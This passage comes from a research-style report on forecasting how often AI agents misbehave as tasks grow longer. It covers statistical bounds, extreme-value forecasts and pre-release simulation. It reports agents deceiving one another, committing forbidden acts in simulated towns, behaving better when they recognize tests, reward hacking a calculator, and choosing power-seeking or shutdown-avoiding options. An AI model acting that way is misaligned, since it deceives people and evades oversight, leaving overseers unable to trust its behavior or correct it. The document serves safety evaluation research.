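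Krsteski and Meyer predict how tasks rank within a benchmark, not how hard the benchmark is overall, so even perfect predictions wouldn't give a safety forecaster a failure rate. They also don't hold out the hardest tasks. There is even less evidence on predicting propensities. The closest result is from Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, who found that adding propensity ratings slightly improved predictions on unseen exam benchmarks.

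### What clean runs rule out

Often there is no curve to fit, because the agent never misbehaved in testing. If it misbehaves in a share p of runs, the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the clean record:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 runs with no misbehavior, the upper 95% bound on the misbehavior rate is 1%. If a company then gives the agent 10,000 similar jobs, it can't rule out misbehavior in 100 of them. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean runs.

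The bound depends on the runs being independent. Suppose the 300 runs were ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the agent always misbehaves on some tasks and never on others. Repeat attempts at a task then add no evidence, so the 300 clean runs count as only 30, and the bound is about 10%.

The bound also applies only to runs of the same length. If the 300 clean runs had 20 steps each, the risk could still be as high as 1% per 20 steps. A 1,000-step run contains 50 such stretches, so the risk over the whole run could be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. This assumes that the risk per step doesn't rise. If it does, the short runs put no limit on the risk in long ones.

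### Forecasting from near misses

A model can come close to misbehaving in a test without doing so. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to forecast behavior that never appeared in testing. They measure each query's elicitation probability, p, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behavior. They can estimate p by sampling many responses, or calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each word of a particular bad answer.

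Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest p. To forecast how high p will go in a larger set, Jones and colleagues convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the statistics of record floods and heat waves, says that the top end of many distributions takes one of a few standard shapes. If these scores follow one called the Gumbel, then

log(1/n) = aψₙ + b

where ψₙ is the score that one query in n exceeds. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line.

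Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability p above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a p above 1%. Between these two thresholds, −log p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Under this model, it falls by another third with every tenfold increase in the number of queries, n. One query in 10,000 should then exceed 4.6%, and one in 100,000 should exceed 13%, although the test of 1,000 queries contained nothing that high.

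The first set of experiments tested for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

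The second set is closer to misbehavior by agents. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 system prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, such as instructions to act as a sales or medical assistant, and asked the model two-option questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 5 percentage points on average, against 12 for the simpler method. A developer would most need forecasts for questions where no prompt in the test had pushed that probability above 50%. On those questions, the forecast was off by 14 points and the simpler method by 18. The researchers caution that a model may behave differently in open-ended situations than on multiple-choice questions.

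Jones and colleagues assume that deployment brings more queries from the same source as the test. They did not study what happens when the kind of query changes, so their forecasts don't cover longer or harder tasks.

A rare kind of failure can defeat the method even when the source stays the same. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) considers a failure that affects a share ε of cases and follows a different pattern from the rest. The chance that m test cases all miss it and at least one of N deployment cases contains it is

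(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

If the rare kind of case has a frequency ε of 1 in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that it will be absent from a test of 1,000 cases but appear in a deployment of 100,000. The ten highest test scores would then all come from ordinary cases, so a line fitted to them would provide no information about the rare kind.

Applying the method to agents would also be expensive. Researchers can't calculate p for a whole run from a few words of output, so they would have to estimate it by repeating the run. Estimating p for 1,000 tasks from 100 runs each takes 100,000 runs, and 100 runs are still too few to distinguish a p of 0.1% from zero on any single task.

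### Forecasting from the first days

An operator who can't test an agent for weeks might try to predict its later behavior from how it starts. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Emergence World*, using five simulated towns of ten agents each, which ran for 15 days. The agents could talk, trade and vote. They could also punch each other, steal and burn down buildings, though the rules forbade these acts. Four towns each used a different language model, and the fifth used all four.

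In the town where agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, they committed no crimes. In the Gemini 3 Flash town, the crime total rose almost linearly for all 15 days. In the Grok 4.1 Fast town, violence broke out in a burst, and every agent was dead within four days. Akkil and colleagues report that the crime counts had diverged within the first week and that the outcomes were essentially fixed by then. They conclude that early prediction looks achievable.

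They reached this conclusion after seeing the outcomes, without making a forecast first. The Grok town's outcome was visible in the first week because it had already happened by then. The single-model towns differed only in their model, so someone who had seen one earlier run of each might have predicted the outcomes without any early data. A better test would run many towns on the same model and check whether the first week shows which ones will turn out badly.

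In the mixed town, the running total of crimes rose quickly and then leveled off, so extrapolating from the first days would have predicted far too many crimes. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behavior had subsided on its own or that the agents had begun to restrain each other. Deaths may also be a reason, since only three of the ten agents survived and two agents had committed 91% of the violations. Crimes per living agent per day would have been easier to interpret than the running total.

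A forecast also applies only to the type of misbehavior that was measured. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deception, with 18 cases in which an agent told others it was out of credits when records showed it wasn't.

Within a single run, some early warnings work better than guessing. *AgentForesight* (2026) trained a small model to watch teams of agents and flag the step where a run goes wrong. The model raised false alarms on 2.4% of the good runs, compared with 86% for GPT-4.1, and found the right step in 59.5% of the bad ones. But a monitor could score well overall just by recognizing tasks that usually fail, and such a monitor wouldn't help an operator decide which of two attempts at the same task to stop. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) examines whether monitors also detect anything about the particular run.

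### Why safety curves may transfer worse than capability curves

Longer programming tasks mostly require more of the same skills as shorter ones, but longer runs can also contain new opportunities to misbehave. For example, the agent may come across a password at step 400 or fill the disk at step 700. If nothing like this happens in the first 100 steps, a curve fitted to misbehavior rates from those steps can't account for it. Some trends also can't continue indefinitely. SpecBench's gap between visible and hidden tests grew with program size, but it can't exceed 100 points.

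Agents can also recognize tests and behave better in them. If how often they recognize tests depends on task length, measured misbehavior can show a trend even when the true rate is constant. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 5% of runs at every length when it doesn't realize it is being tested, and never when it does. If it recognizes 80% of the 10-step tests, which look artificial, and 20% of the 100-step ones, the measured rates will be 1% and 4%. A curve fitted to them will wrongly predict a further rise on longer tasks. If the long tests look more artificial instead, the curve will fall. Capability curves should be less affected, because an agent has less reason to hide its ability on ordinary work.

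Developers also replace models every few months, and a curve describes only the model it was fitted to. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested how well OpenAI could predict its next model's misbehavior. They took real ChatGPT conversations with the old model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehavior and disallowed content. For GPT-5.4, they finalized their predictions before looking at its rates in actual use. The models suspected a test about as rarely in the simulated conversations as in real ones, and far less often than in traditional safety tests.

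Across 60 predictions for three releases, predicted and actual rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), and most predictions were within a factor of two to five. This is among the best evidence that misbehavior rates can be forecast. But for GPT-5.4, the method was no better on average than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. It did beat that assumption on 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

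The largest prediction error was for calculator hacking, a form of reward hacking that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, especially in how the tools behaved, rather than to changes in what users asked. Agents depend on tools far more than chat assistants do. The study also predicted only a new model's next reply in familiar conversations, so it did not test longer work.

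### A decisive test

None of these studies fits a misbehavior curve to short tasks and then tests whether it predicts misbehavior on longer ones. This test would require a large experiment but no new methods.

Researchers could use tasks in which each longer version continues the shorter one, as Zhao suggests for task success. They might build 100 tasks, each with versions requiring 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 steps, and run the three shorter versions ten times each, for a total of 3,000 runs per agent. They would record opportunities for violations as well as the violations themselves, and would have to use the same version of the agent throughout.

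Forecasters would then receive these results and the list of tools and permissions for the longer tasks. Before anyone ran the 300-step and 1,000-step versions, each forecaster would publicly register a predicted rate and a 90% interval for each version. Registering predictions first matters because, as the two invented curves show, an analyst who has seen the long-task results can always find a curve that fits both those and the short-task results.

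The fitted curves should be compared with two simple forecasts. One assumes the misbehavior rate stays at the level measured at 100 steps, and the other assumes a constant risk per step. A fitted curve adds predictive value only if it is more accurate than both.

To compare forecasts, researchers can use the logarithmic score. If a forecaster gives a probability q and a share y of the long runs contain misbehavior, the score is

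−[ y × log q + (1 − y) × log(1 − q) ]

Lower scores are better, and the best possible forecast is q = y. If 40% of the 1,000-step runs contained misbehavior, the power curve's forecast of 59% would score 0.75 and the ceiling curve's forecast of 29% would score 0.70. Repeating the 100-step rate of 9.9% would score 0.99, and a perfect forecast would score 0.67. Both curves would beat the unchanged rate, even though their forecasts would miss by 19 and 11 percentage points.

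The intervals need a separate calibration check. About nine in ten of the 90% intervals should contain the measured rate, after allowing for chance variation in the long runs. Testing one agent at two lengths gives too few intervals to judge this. Testing ten agents at two lengths for three kinds of misbehavior would give 60, and about 54 of them should contain the measured rate. Intervals for similar agents will tend to miss together, so even 60 is a modest number.

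The test could also hold out every task from one field, such as finance, to show whether the curve applies to a new kind of work. Repeating the long runs with the developer's next model would show how long a forecast stays useful. If the forecasts did well at 1,000 steps, operators would have reason to trust similar forecasts for tasks about ten times as long as the longest one measured, but a forecast for 10,000 steps would need a separate test.
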